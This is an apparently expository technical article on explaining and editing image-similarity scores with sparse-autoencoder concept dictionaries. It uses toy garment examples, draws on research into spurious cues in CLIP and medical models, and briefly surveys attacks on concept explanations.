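Completeness depends on exact reconstruction, which real dictionaries don't achieve. Let $r_a$ and $r_b$ be the parts of the two embeddings that the concepts leave out. These include the autoencoder's constant vector $b_d$, since no concept owns it. The sum then becomes

$$\sum_k e_k=2\,(a\cdot b)-r_a\cdot b-r_b\cdot a.$$

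Suppose both toy embeddings contained an extra $(0,0,1)$ that no concept explains. Their dot product would be 11.6, but the entries would sum to 18.0 instead of twice the dot product, 23.2. Each image accounts for 2.6 of the missing 5.2, because removing every concept from it leaves only the extra vector, whose dot product with the other, unedited image is 2.6. The unexplained part also changes the existing entries. The entry for background rises from 10.4 to 13.6 because the background direction overlaps the extra vector.

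For cosine, completeness fails even when the dictionary is exact. In the example, the entries sum to 0.844, while twice the cosine is 1.782. The proof requires that removing a concept subtract one term from the score and leave the others unchanged. But removing a concept also changes the embedding's length, which the cosine divides by, so every other concept's contribution changes too. Because cosine doesn't depend on length, shrinking every concept in one image by 1% leaves the score unchanged. For very small removals, the changes in the score from reducing each of that image's concepts separately therefore cancel out.

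A system that scales each embedding to length 1 and then takes dot products gets the same cosine scores, but its entries depend on whether it rescales after a removal. If it doesn't, its entries are the dot-product entries divided by the original lengths, which gives about 0.289 for stripes, 0.241 for neckline and 1.252 for background. These do sum to 1.782, and the stripes entry is positive again. An explanation vector has to use the same order of operations as the system it is meant to explain.

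### From one pair to a group

One pair of photographs may be a fluke. For a group $G$ of images, Roberts and colleagues average the explanation vectors over all pairs:

$$e_G=\frac{1}{\binom{|G|}{2}}\sum_{i<j}e(a_i,a_j),\qquad \binom{|G|}{2}=\frac{|G|\,(|G|-1)}{2}.$$

Here $|G|$ is the number of images, and the condition $i<j$ makes each pair count once. Three images form three pairs, and 250 images form 31,125. To see what the average does, add an image C to the toy example, a striped top with the same neckline but no visible wall. Its activations are 2, 1 and 0, so its embedding is $(2,1,0)$. The dot-product entries are:

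| Pair | Stripes | Neckline | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2.4 | 2.0 | 10.4 |
| A and C | 10.4 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| B and C | 2.4 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Average | 5.07 | 2.0 | 5.07 |

A resembles B mainly because of the background wall and C mainly because of the stripes, even though the two concepts look equally important on average. A designer looking for an unwanted concept would want to see the spread across pairs as well as the mean, because a concept that dominates a tenth of all searches can look harmless when averaged over all of them.

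Roberts and colleagues also describe a version for search, which keeps one image fixed as the query and averages only over its pairs with a set of results. Using a striped, long-sleeved shirt as the query, they drew a map that places results with similar explanation vectors near one another. In one cluster of similar garments, the neckline, contrast and stripe concepts contributed most to the similarity, and a random sample from the cluster contained striped T-shirts. If this contrast concept is c1245, as seems likely, the unwanted concept contributed to the similarity across a whole set of results and not only in the shirt and blouse pair. In a dissimilar cluster, c467 (striped long-sleeve shirts) and c1316 (T-shirts with a central print) contributed most, and the sample contained only printed T-shirts.

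Averaging explanations over a group of images can also reveal concepts other than the one used to select them. The researchers took the 250 garments that most strongly activate the stripe concept and averaged the explanations within each cluster. Printed T-shirts dominated one cluster, and garments with straps (c1339) dominated another.

### Whether the entries predict the score

Completeness doesn't cover cosine or Euclidean distance, so Roberts and colleagues tested those two scores by experiment. They drew 3,000 random pairs of embeddings and computed the score and the 1,500-entry explanation vector for each. On 80% of the pairs they fitted a linear regression, which learns one weight per entry and predicts the score from the weighted sum. They then checked the predictions on the remaining 20% by computing

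$$R^2=1-\frac{\text{sum of squared prediction errors}}{\text{sum of squared deviations from the mean score}}.$$

A perfect prediction gives 1. Predicting the mean score every time gives 0, and anything worse than that gives a negative number.

The explanation vectors averaged 0.94 for cosine and 0.87 for negative Euclidean distance over six backbones and ten runs. The researchers compared them with three alternatives. The first was CSIM, the concept-based score from their earlier study, whose vector holds the product of the two images' activations for each concept. It reached 0.88 and 0.85. Blurring the images instead of editing the embeddings gave 0.73 and 0.82. Adding the gradients of the two images, a standard way to find influential pixels, gave 0.74 and 0.63. The 0.02 lead over CSIM on Euclidean distance is small compared with the variation of about 0.07 in both results.

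The appendix repeats the experiment with dictionaries of other sizes. Each cell gives $R^2$ for cosine and then for negative Euclidean distance:

| Concepts | Explanation vector | CSIM products | Blurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.90 / 0.93 | 0.86 / 0.84 | 0.81 / 0.87 |
| 500 | 0.96 / 0.97 | 0.88 / 0.85 | 0.83 / 0.89 |
| 1,000 | 0.97 / 0.95 | −866 / −899 | 0.80 / 0.87 |
| 1,500 | 0.94 / 0.87 | −6,779 / −5,839 | 0.73 / 0.82 |
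| 2,000 | −14.8 / −230 | −419,202 / −268,497 | 0.66 / 0.77 |

The main figures for CSIM match its result with 500 concepts, its best size. When both methods use 500 concepts, the explanation vectors score 0.96 and 0.97 against CSIM's 0.88 and 0.85, a wider margin than in the main figures.

The predictions from explanation vectors become much less accurate at 2,000 concepts. The paper doesn't explain why, but a plausible cause is the small training set. The regression trains on 2,400 of the 3,000 pairs, which gives it 4.8 pairs per weight with 500 concepts, 1.6 with 1,500, and only 1.2 with 2,000. With so little data per weight, a regression tends to fit noise in its training pairs and predict poorly on new ones.

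That can't be the whole explanation, because the blurring vectors remain usable at 2,000 concepts. The difference may be that explanation vectors consist mostly of zeros. If a concept is active in only two or three training pairs, its weight depends on those few scores, and one test pair with a strong activation can produce an absurd prediction. CSIM's products are zero unless both images contain the concept, so they have even more zeros, which may be why they collapse at only 1,000 concepts. This explanation is an inference that could be tested by training on more pairs, which are easy to generate, or by penalizing large weights. If either restored the predictions, the regression would be at fault, and these results would give a designer no reason to avoid a dictionary of 2,000 concepts.

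Results in the appendix also support counting both images. Vectors built from the fall in only one image did worse at every size up to 1,500 concepts, where they reached at most 0.36 for cosine and less than zero for Euclidean distance. In the earlier CSIM study, Roberts and colleagues suggested explaining a pair by subtracting one image's activations from the other's. Those differences never predicted the score better than the mean did. This is unsurprising because swapping the images reverses the sign of every difference but leaves the score unchanged, so no set of weights can work for both orders.

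### Why a good prediction doesn't validate a single entry

The $R^2$ of 0.94 shows that the vector as a whole contains the information needed to work out the score. It doesn't show whether an individual entry is right, which is what a designer looking at the entry for c1245 wants to know, because the weights are fitted to whatever entries the regression is given. If every background entry were multiplied by −1, one weight would change sign and the predictions would stay the same. The entries could even be mixed. In the toy example, one could replace the stripes entry with stripes plus background (12.8) and the background entry with stripes minus background (−8.0). Neither number would describe a single concept, but a regression trained on such vectors would make the same predictions.

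Checking the plain sum, with no weights to learn, is stricter but still not enough, because every dictionary that rebuilds the embeddings exactly passes this test. For example, if we describe the toy images with the three axes $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$ instead of the named concepts, the entries become 7.68, 2.0 and 5.12. They again sum to 14.8, but none of them represents the background.

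In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (CVPR 2026), Kumar and Ahuja examine the same weakness in explanations of classifiers. They call an explanation faithful if a rule, called a surrogate, can recover the model's output from the explanation. If the surrogate has many learned weights, those weights may make up for what the explanation lacks.

Kumar and Ahuja tested such measures by starting with an explanation known to be perfect. They took a classifier for 101 kinds of object and used the weights of its last layer as the concepts and their importances. They next replaced the importances with random numbers, and then the concept directions too. A sound measure should give a worse result at each step. One earlier measure, which trains a small network with about a million weights, recovered the classifier's top choice for 9% of images with the perfect explanation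 and for 97.6% with the fully random one. Another gave a perfect result with random importances because it never used them. Kumar and Ahuja's own measure, SURF, multiplies each concept's strength by its stated importance and adds up the results, without any training. Its average error rose from 0 with the perfect explanation to 2.70 with random importances and 3.17 with random concept directions as well.

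Roberts and colleagues fitted a regression with 1,500 learned weights as a surrogate. It is far simpler than a million-weight network, but the same check would suit it, which means repeating the experiment with random concept directions and measuring how far $R^2$ falls. They compared their vectors with CSIM, blurring and gradients, but report no comparison with a random dictionary. For the dot product, a direct counterpart to SURF would also be possible by halving the sum of the entries and comparing the result with the score. Any gap would come from the parts of the embeddings that the concepts miss.

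A random dictionary might do better than expected. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on language models while holding some components at or near random values. These autoencoders came close to normally trained ones on how interpretable their concepts looked (0.87 against 0.90) and matched them on targeted edits to the model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72). The researchers also built synthetic data from 3,200 known directions, some common and some rare. The autoencoders explained about 71% of the variance, but three of the four types recovered only 7–9% of the directions. TopK, the type that Roberts and colleagues used, did best with 43%. The recovered directions were almost entirely the most common ones.

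These dictionaries had 32 directions for every entry in the vectors they described, far more than a fashion dictionary of 1,500 concepts has. With fewer directions to choose from, random ones would probably rebuild the embeddings less well. The bias towards common directions may even help with a backdrop that appears throughout a catalogue. A cue that occurs in a small share of the photographs is more likely to be missing or distorted, even if the total looks good.

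Sparse autoencoders did comparatively well in Kumar and Ahuja's benchmark of seven concept-based methods. On the object classifier they had the lowest error, and the explanation's top class matched the model's for 99.2% of images, but about a fifth of the probability was on the wrong classes. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods was faithful. The supplement to *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* adds that a low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee faithfulness, because there is no clear way to convert it into an error in the model's output.

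Kumar and Ahuja also object to tests that delete concepts and measure the change in output, which is how each entry of the explanation vector is computed. First, a deletion may leave part of a concept behind or damage another one. This happens in the toy example, where subtracting A's background also takes 1.2 from the position where the stripes are. Second, the edited embedding may be out-of-distribution, and a complicated network can behave erratically on inputs unlike any real image. This second objection is weaker here because the edited embedding goes into a short formula rather than a network. The formula always returns a sensible number, but that number may not be the score the two tops would have had in front of different walls.

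Making the contributions add up to the total would not solve the problem either. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied popular methods that guarantee this, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. They proved that, for models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, these contributions can be no better than random guessing at showing how changing one feature affects the output. They recommend changing the feature and running the model again, which is close to what Roberts and colleagues do with concepts.

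Linear models are an exception to the theorem, and the dot product is linear in each image when the other is fixed. In the toy pair, removing half of B's background lowers the dot product by 3.2, half of the 6.4 for removing all of it. The same half removal lowers the cosine by only 0.091, far less than half of the 0.622 for full removal. A designer who wants to weaken a concept without deleting it therefore has to recompute the cosine at the intended strength instead of scaling down the concept's cosine entry in proportion.

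## Deciding whether a concept should count

A large entry in the explanation vector shows that a concept affects the score, but users may want that effect. Before removing the concept, a designer has to determine what the search is for, whether the concept would still indicate true matches in new pictures, whether it affects many pairs or only one, and who would be worse off without it.

### The same background as a nuisance and as evidence

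In the toy example, image A is a striped top in front of a wall, B is a plain top in front of the same wall, and C is a striped top with no wall in view. If A is the query, B and C tie, each with a dot product of 7.4 and a cosine of about 0.891, because B's wall makes up for its missing stripes.

For a garment search, the wall is a nuisance concept. Subtracting it from all three embeddings leaves $(2,1,0)$ for A, $(0,1,0)$ for B and $(2,1,0)$ for C. The dot product with A is now 5 for C and 1 for B, so a shopper looking for striped tops sees C first.

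Now suppose the same vectors came from wildlife photographs. A shows a zebra in tall grass, B an antelope in the same grass, and C a zebra with no grass in view. An ecologist searching for similar habitats needs to compare the grass and ignore the stripes. Subtracting the stripes' contribution gives B a score of 5 and C a score of 1. The embeddings, the dictionary and the explanation vectors are the same in both cases, so they don't determine which concept to remove.

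Some concepts reflect both nuisance variation and useful evidence. The contrast between garment and background (c1245) presumably depends on the colours of both the garment and the wall, so removing this concept might make black and grey shirts harder to tell apart.

A concept can also have a large entry without affecting the order of the results. If every photograph in the catalogue had the wall at the same strength as B, the wall would add 6.4 to every dot product with A, and no candidate would move up or down. Roberts and colleagues suggest correcting the importance rankings for how uniform a concept is, but they haven't tested this. The correction would suit a ranked search, but in a system that treats two photographs as the same product above a fixed score, a shared wall could still lift unrelated pairs over the threshold.

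### Whether the concept would predict a match in new pictures

A backdrop can be a good predictor of product similarity within one catalogue. If a brand photographs all its striped shirts against one wall, two pictures with that wall probably show similar shirts. The backdrop would no longer be a good predictor once customers started uploading pictures from their phones.

To check for this, a designer can collect pairs labelled as matches or non-matches, both from the catalogue and from another source, such as the phone pictures, and compare the concept's entries. If the background entry is higher for matches than for non-matches in the catalogue but not in the phone pictures, the concept probably reflects where a photograph came from. People have to supply the labels. The review *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* argues that AI systems can't separate causally relevant features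 from spurious ones without human intervention and validation.

Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, studied a case where the source of the images misled a medical model. They imitated the early COVID-19 pandemic, when few X-rays of COVID patients were available. They combined 2,597 chest X-rays without COVID, collected by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) between 1992 and 2015, with 535 X-rays (342 COVID-positive and 193 negative) from a GitHub collection that drew on many sources. They embedded the images with PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP trained further on radiology images and their captions, and trained a linear classifier on the embeddings to detect COVID.

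Averaged over positive and negative images, the classifier's test accuracy was 88.6%. It classified all 45 NIH images correctly, but its accuracy on the GitHub images was only 75.2%, and it labelled 10 of the 25 COVID-negative GitHub images (40%) as positive. With so few images, the true false positive rate for GitHub images could plausibly be anywhere from about 23% to 59%, but chance is unlikely to explain the difference in false positive rates between the two sources.

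### Tracing a similarity score to pairs of regions

To find the cause, Kauffmann and colleagues used BiLRP, which divides the dot product of two embeddings among pairs of features, one from each image. It extends layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts with one output of a network and divides it among the neurons in the layer below according to how much each contributed. LRP repeats this step down to the pixels. BiLRP does the same for pairs of neurons:

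$$R_{jj'}=\sum_{k,k'}\frac{z_{jk}\,z_{j'k'}}{\sum_{l,l'}z_{lk}\,z_{l'k'}}\,R_{kk'}.$$

Here $R_{kk'}$ is the part of the score that belongs to neuron $k$ in the first image together with neuron $k'$ in the second, and $z_{jk}$ is how much neuron $j$ in the layer below contributes to neuron $k$. An equivalent calculation is faster. It runs ordinary LRP once for each entry of each embedding and combines the results:

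$$\text{BiLRP}(a\cdot b)=\sum_k \text{LRP}(a_k)\otimes\text{LRP}(b_k).$$

The symbol $\otimes$ means that every feature's share in the first image is multiplied by every feature's share in the second. There are far too many pairs of pixels to display, so the researchers summed them into pairs of patches and left out those near zero.

For a small example, take two X-rays with embeddings $(4,1)$ and $(3,2)$, whose dot product is 14. In the first X-ray, printed text contributes 3 of the 4 and the lungs contribute the other 1, while the second entry comes entirely from the lungs. In the second X-ray, the 3 comes entirely from text, and the 2 comes half from text and half from the lungs. Multiplying the shares for each entry and adding the results gives:

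| | Text in second image | Lungs in second image |
|---|---|---|
| Text in first image | 9 | 0 |
| Lungs in first image | 4 | 1 |

The four numbers add up to 14, and 9 of that comes from matching text with text. The table also lists the 4 from lungs and text separately, whereas an explanation vector would count a mixed term like this towards both concepts.

BiLRP highlights the patches a similarity comes from but doesn't name what they show, so a person still has to recognise them as text. It also needs access to the backbone's inner layers and, in this form, explains only dot products. Explanation vectors don't need that access and aren't limited to dot products.

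In the real X-rays, BiLRP traced the similarity between COVID-positive pairs to text-like annotations that appeared in both images. A map of the embeddings grouped the X-rays more by source than by disease. LRP helped explain the classifier's false positives. The classifier used annotations in the upper right corner as evidence against COVID, and most of its negative training images were NIH images with such marks. The GitHub negatives had different annotations, so the classifier often labeled those X-rays positive.

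Kauffmann and colleagues could also have found the gap by checking accuracy separately for each source, but only if they had known the sources and had a task to test on. BiLRP needed neither, which is a considerable advantage for a search engine with no record of where its photographs came from.

### Accuracy after removing the response to text

The same researchers then looked for similar problems in general-purpose models. They tested the original CLIP and two models trained without captions, SimCLR and BarlowTwins, and compared them with a model trained on labelled images. All four used the ResNet50 architecture and had to classify eight kinds of truck and sixteen kinds of fish from ImageNet. Using BiLRP, the researchers traced CLIP's similarity between two pictures of garbage trucks to a text logo in the lower left corner of both. For some pairs of fish pictures, the similarity came from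 the people in them instead of the fish.

The researchers next made these cues useless for telling the classes apart. They added a logo to every truck picture, and for the fish they kept only pictures with people and rebalanced the classes. The accuracies were:

| Model | Trucks | Trucks, all with logos | Fish | Fish, all with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% |
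| CLIP, text response removed | 85.2% | 85.0% | – | – |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| BarlowTwins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Trained on labels | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% |

CLIP lost 4.5 points because of the logos, while the other models lost at most 0.6. Kauffmann and colleagues attribute the difference to CLIP's training, which matches images with captions and so rewards attention to any text in the picture. SimCLR and BarlowTwins learn to recognise when two crops come from the same photograph. A person in the middle of the picture often makes this easy, regardless of which fish the person is holding.

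To remove the reliance on text, the researchers deleted from an early layer of CLIP the feature maps (grids of values that each respond to one kind of local pattern) that responded most to text. Accuracy on the trucks with logos rose from 80.5% to 85.0%, and accuracy on the original pictures was 85.2%, so the edit does not appear to have reduced accuracy on this task. The edit required no retraining, but a search engine that adopted it would have to recompute every stored embedding. The researchers tested classification, not search, and report no comparable result for fish or for PubMedCLIP.

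The researchers also studied a fault detector that scores a product photograph by its distance from photographs of intact products. The detector relied partly on very fine detail unrelated to faults. When the researchers switched to a better method of shrinking the images, which smooths away such detail, the share of faulty products it missed rose from 4% to 26%. Slightly blurring the input restored most of the detector's performance. A nuisance concept can therefore cause errors even when image quality improves.

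*Nature Machine Intelligence* has since published the study. *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, an announcement from BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where several of the researchers work, adds that PubMedCLIP inherited its use of text from CLIP. Any other system built on CLIP could inherit the same flaw.

### Whether newer models have the same problem

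CLIP dates from 2021 and the ResNet50 architecture is older, but more recent work has found other irrelevant cues in newer architectures. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde et al., 2025) used four medical datasets to identify and reduce biases caused by data artifacts in vision transformers as well as older networks. The background concepts that Roberts and colleagues found near the top of their rankings came from DINOv3, released in 2025.

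This makes it unlikely that newer training methods have solved the general problem, but it doesn't show whether the newest models depend on text as CLIP did. Training on captions probably made CLIP sensitive to text, and DINOv3 learns without them. The fish results are still a reason for caution, because SimCLR and BarlowTwins also learned without captions and relied on people in the images instead.

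A designer can easily adapt the logo test to any new model by adding the same logo to a sample of unrelated pictures, recomputing the embeddings, and measuring how much more similar the pictures have become. A large increase in similarity means that text can make unrelated products match.

### One pair or many

A nuisance concept in a single image pair may not justify changing a whole search engine. Group explanations can help because they cover many pairs.

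Roberts and colleagues mapped the 250 garments with the strongest stripe activations, placing similar embeddings close together. Short-sleeved striped shirts clustered on one side and long-sleeved ones on the other. The researchers suggest a designer could use such a map to find and remove unwanted clustering. For instance, if the backdrop concept dominated a cluster of otherwise unrelated garments, it would be affecting a whole region of the catalogue.

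Their map for a single query is weaker evidence. The map groups images by explanation, so images in the same cluster will naturally share one. The random samples from two clusters are more independent, and they looked the way the explanations suggested. But the researchers had picked out those clusters as particularly interesting and judged the samples themselves.

Comparing the cluster with random groups would strengthen this evidence, because a concept present in nearly every photograph could rank near the top for a random group too. If the backdrop contributes much more to similarity within a cluster than between random pairs, it is probably part of why those images were grouped together.

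A designer who has found one suspicious pair can look for more with the retrieval task of Roberts and colleagues, which they call Exemplar Retrieval. For an original pair $(a,b)$ and a candidate pair $(c,d)$, the ranking score is

$$e(a,b)\cdot e(c,d).$$

In the toy example, the explanation vector for A and B is $(2.4,\,2.0,\,10.4)$ for stripes, neckline and background, so A and B match mainly because of the wall. A pair with the vector $(2,2,9)$ scores 102.4, while A and C, which match mainly because of their stripes, score 53.9. The method correctly ranks the pair with the shared wall higher.

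The dot product also gives higher scores to pairs with large entries. A pair with the vector $(12,12,12)$ would score 177.6, although its similarity has no main cause, while A and B get only 117.9 when compared with themselves. Dividing by the lengths of the vectors would fix this, giving about 0.79 for that pair and almost 1 for the pair with $(2,2,9)$. The problem should be milder when the entries come from cosine, because they then don't grow with the length of the embeddings.

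Roberts and colleagues illustrate the task with four pairs, which match by stripes, dark colour, neckline and sleeve style. In all four cases, searching with explanation vectors produced better examples than the baseline of searching for pairs with a similar cosine score. The baseline was weak because two pairs can have the same cosine score for entirely different reasons. The four examples make the idea plausible, but the paper gives no success rate over a larger set of pairs and no ratings from independent judges.

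An earlier method, from *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), starts from one image rather than a pair. The user highlights patches, and the method adds up their concept activations, keeps the strongest concepts and finds other images that activate them. This suits a designer who can already point to the wall they suspect. Exemplar Retrieval would be more useful to a designer who has only a bad match and doesn't know its cause, because they could retrieve pairs with a similar explanation and count how many are also bad matches.

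### Who gains and who loses

Suppose a marketplace carries both studio photographs from large brands and pictures that people take at home. If the backdrop counts towards similarity, a search from a studio photograph will tend to favour other studio photographs, and home sellers will appear lower in the results even when their garments match better. Removing the backdrop's contribution would help home sellers and the shoppers who want their clothes, but it could hurt sellers of white garments if the concept also carries information about pale fabric.

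Average accuracy can hide such losses. The eight truck classes in the study by Kauffmann and colleagues include police vans and moving vans, and lettering on the side of a van is real evidence of what it is for. Overall accuracy after the edit was 85.2%, but accuracy could still have dropped for police vans and risen for pickups. A designer should therefore compare results for each kind of garment, seller and query before and after a removal, starting with those where the concept is most likely to be useful.

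The harm a mistake could do also matters. A shopper can scroll past a badly matched shirt, but a hospital that removes all text from an X-ray comparison might also remove a marker for the left or right side of the body. In such a case, someone who knows what the marks mean should help decide.

### When someone has tampered with the explanation

These decisions rely on explanations that someone else may be able to manipulate. Brown and Kvinge (2021), in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, attacked the older method of Kim and colleagues, which learns a concept's vector from example pictures. They slightly altered the pictures so that the method would learn the wrong vector.

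For an example image $x_i$, the attack looks for the change

$$\delta_i=\arg\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \|h(x_i+\delta)-\mu\|.$$

$h$ gives the network's internal values for an image, and $\mu$ is the average of those values over pictures of a different concept. The limit $\epsilon$ was 8/255, so no pixel value could change by more than about 3% of its range. Brown and Kvinge changed corgi pictures in this way until the network's internal values for them resembled those for honeycomb textures. The method then rated corgis as important for recognising honeycomb.

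The attack can also hide a concept that matters. In four layers of an image classifier, attacking the examples lowered the importance of stripes for recognising zebras from between 0.66 and 0.90 to between 0.17 and 0.44. Random noise alone lowered the score in one layer from 0.90 to 0.62, so concept scores can be unreliable even without an attack.

An attacker needs a copy of the model, or a substitute for it, and the ability to alter the example images, which teams often store centrally and reuse. Changes designed on one network also made stripes look unimportant in a second network and in most of the tested layers of a third. The attacker doesn't need to know which explanation method the team uses, as long as the method learns concepts by separating examples with a linear classifier, as many do.

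A second explanation method adds little protection if it relies on the same examples as the first. Brown and Kvinge found that their altered pictures also disrupted a method that generates images to show what a neuron responds to. On a measure of visual difference, the generated images differed from normal ones by 1.34 to 1.39, compared with 0.26 between two normal runs. But random noise produced differences of 1.14 to 1.21, so most of the effect didn't require a carefully designed attack.

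Brown and Kvinge changed only the images that show the concept. The concept's vector also depends on the images chosen to represent everything else. *Concept Activation Vectors* (Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues, 2025) shows that an attacker can exploit that choice too, so a team that wants to protect its concepts has to control both sets of images.

This attack doesn't carry over directly to the explanation vectors of Roberts and colleagues, because a sparse autoencoder doesn't need labelled examples. Someone who can add pictures to the catalogue could still influence what the autoencoder learns, or supply some of the few crops that people use to name a concept. The activations also may not be robust. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (Li, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025) found that, in language models, tiny changes to the input could alter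 the activations without much change in the model's own internal values.

BiLRP would make a better second check because it uses neither example pictures nor a dictionary. If the explanation vector attributes a match to stripes while BiLRP highlights the wall, the designer has a reason to investigate before removing anything. Both methods depend on the same backbone, though, so they could agree and both be wrong. The designer can also check without an explanation method by editing the photograph to put a different wall behind one of the garments, computing a new embedding and seeing whether the score changes about as much as the background entry predicted.

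## Removing the concept when the score is computed

Suppose the designer of a garment search wants it to ignore the wall behind the clothes. Several formulas can remove the wall from the comparison, but they can give very different scores. For the same pair of photographs, one lowers the cosine from 0.891 to 0.447 and another raises it to 0.942.

The pair is A and B from the worked example, a striped top and a plain one with similar necklines, both in front of the same wall. Image C shows the striped top with no wall in view and has the embedding $(2,1,0)$. Before any edit, B and C tie as matches for A. The table compares five ways the designer can remove the background. Each edit made to B is also made to C.

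| Edit | A becomes | B becomes | Dot product, A and B | Cosine, A and B | Cosine, A and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3.2, 1, 1.6) | (1.2, 1, 1.6) | 7.4 | 0.891 | 0.891 |
| Subtract from both | (2, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | 1.0 | 0.447 | 1.000 |
| Subtract from A only | (2, 1, 0) | unchanged | 3.4 | 0.680 | 1.000 |
| Subtract from B only | unchanged | (0, 1, 0) | 1.0 | 0.269 | 0.891 |
| Project out of both | (1.28, 1, −0.96) | (0, 1, 0) | 1.0 | 0.530 | 1.000 |
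| Ortho on both | (3.2, 1, −2.4) | (1.2, 1, −0.9) | 7.0 | 0.942 | 0.991 |

### Subtracting the concept

To compute explanation vectors, Roberts and colleagues subtract a concept from one image at a time. A search engine would normally subtract it from both:

$$a'=a-u_k^a v_k,\qquad b'=b-u_k^b v_k.$$

Subtraction requires the dictionary and an activation for each image, but no labels. It doesn't change the other concepts' contributions or the part of the embedding that the dictionary doesn't capture.

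After the wall is removed from both images, A and B share only the neckline, so their dot product is 1. A still has stripes, which B lacks, and their cosine drops to 0.447. A and C now match perfectly.

Removing the wall from A alone gives a different result from removing it from B alone because the background and stripes directions overlap. When only A loses its wall, B's wall still overlaps with A's stripes, which adds 2.4 to the dot product and keeps the cosine at 0.680. When only B loses its wall, B has just a neckline left. The neckline is a small part of A, which still has its stripes and wall, so the cosine falls to 0.269.

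The explanation entry for background was 10.4, but subtracting the background from both images lowers the dot product by only 6.4. Multiplying out the edited dot product shows why:

$$a'\cdot b'=a\cdot b-u_k^a\,(v_k\cdot b)-u_k^b\,(v_k\cdot a)+u_k^a u_k^b\,\|v_k\|^2.$$

The two terms with minus signs add up to the explanation entry $e_k$, so the fall is

$$a\cdot b-a'\cdot b'=e_k-u_k^a u_k^b\,\|v_k\|^2=10.4-2\times 2\times 1=6.4.$$

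The entry double-counts the 4 from matching wall with wall, but actually removing the concept subtracts that 4 only once. If only one of the images contains the concept, the last term is zero and the entry equals the size of the effect.

The same algebra applies when a dictionary splits the wall across entries. If it held two identical background entries, each with an activation of 1 in both images, each would have an explanation entry of 5.2. Removing one would lower the dot product by 4.2, and then removing the other would lower it by only another 2.2. Cosine has no such shortcut, so the designer has to recompute it from the edited embeddings.

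Subtraction can also miss some of the wall in an embedding. If the autoencoder sets the wall's weak activation to zero, as TopK does with all but the largest few activations, subtraction leaves that image unchanged.

### Changing the weights in a list of activations

With CSIM, the score that Roberts and colleagues compute from activations instead of embeddings, a user can remove a concept by changing its weight:

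$$\text{CSIM}_w(a,b)=\cos(w\odot u^a,\;w\odot u^b).$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying two lists entry by entry, and $w$ holds one weight per concept. For stripes, neckline and background, A has the activations $(2,1,2)$ and B has $(0,1,2)$. With all weights at 1, the score is 0.745. Setting the background weight to 0 gives 0.447, the same score as subtracting background from both images. The two methods agree here because the stripes and neckline directions are at right angles and have length 1. They would differ if those directions overlapped.

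A weight of 0.5 gives a score of 0.577. Because the weight applies to both lists, it halves the wall's activation in each image and cuts the product of the two from 4 to 1. To halve the product, a user needs a weight of about 0.71. Roberts and colleagues used only weights of 0 and 1 in their experiments, so nobody has measured how well intermediate weights match what people want.

This removal is the easiest to offer as a set of sliders, but it uses a new score, CSIM. CSIM ignores overlap between directions and anything the dictionary doesn't capture, so A and B start at 0.745 instead of 0.891.

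### Rebuilding the embedding from edited activations

A designer can also rebuild the embedding from the remaining concepts:

$$a'=\sum_{i\neq k}u_i^a v_i+b_d.$$

The result differs from subtraction by exactly the reconstruction error, so this method changes an embedding even when the designer removes nothing. Suppose again that both toy embeddings contain an extra $(0,0,1)$ that no concept explains, so their cosine is 0.901. Without removing anything, rebuilding both gives 0.891, but rebuilding only A gives 0.799 because only B still has the extra part. If the designer also removes the background from both, rebuilding gives 0.447 and subtraction gives 0.577.

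Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues ran into this problem with image classifiers in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026). They wanted to know which sets of concepts a classifier needs for its decision, so they erased concepts from its embeddings and checked whether the decision changed. One of their three erasure methods was SpLiCE, which rewrites an embedding as a short list of concept strengths, then rebuilds the embedding without the unwanted concepts. For two classifiers built on VGG19, rebuilding the embedding often changed the prediction before any concept had been erased, so they dropped SpLiCE for those models.

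The remedy is to add the reconstruction error back after the edit, which gives the same result as subtracting the concept directly. The designers of a search engine therefore have little reason to rebuild unless they want to edit many concepts at once or suspect that the reconstruction error is itself unwanted.

### Projection, and holding the other concepts fixed

For a direction of length 1, projection removes everything along it with the formula

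$$a'=a-(v_k\cdot a)\,v_k.$$

The dot product $v_k\cdot a$ can measure the concept. Computing it during the edit requires only the direction $v_k$, not an autoencoder, and it detects weak traces that an autoencoder would set to zero. But it also picks up other concepts that overlap with the direction.

A's background reading is 3.2, of which 2 comes from the wall and 1.2 from the stripes. Projection removes all 3.2, which also shrinks the stripes' contribution from a length of 2 to 1.6. Since the stripes distinguish A from B, weakening them makes the two more alike, and the cosine is 0.530 instead of 0.447. C loses the same part of its stripes' contribution, even though it has no wall.

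Canizales and colleagues propose a method called Ortho that is meant to prevent this kind of damage. It finds the smallest change to the embedding that brings one concept's reading to zero and leaves every other concept's reading as it was:

$$a'=a-(v_k\cdot a)\,q_k,\qquad q_k=\text{column }k\text{ of }VG^{+},\qquad G=V^\top V.$$

The matrix $G$ contains the dot products between all pairs of directions, and $G^{+}$ is its pseudoinverse, a substitute for the inverse that exists even when some directions are linear combinations of others. If all the directions are at right angles to each other and have length 1, Ortho is the same as projection.

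In the toy example, the formula may change only the third number, because changing either of the others would alter the stripes or neckline reading. It lowers A's third number by 4, to −2.4, and B's by 2.5, to −0.9. This makes the background readings zero, as intended, but raises the cosine to 0.942.

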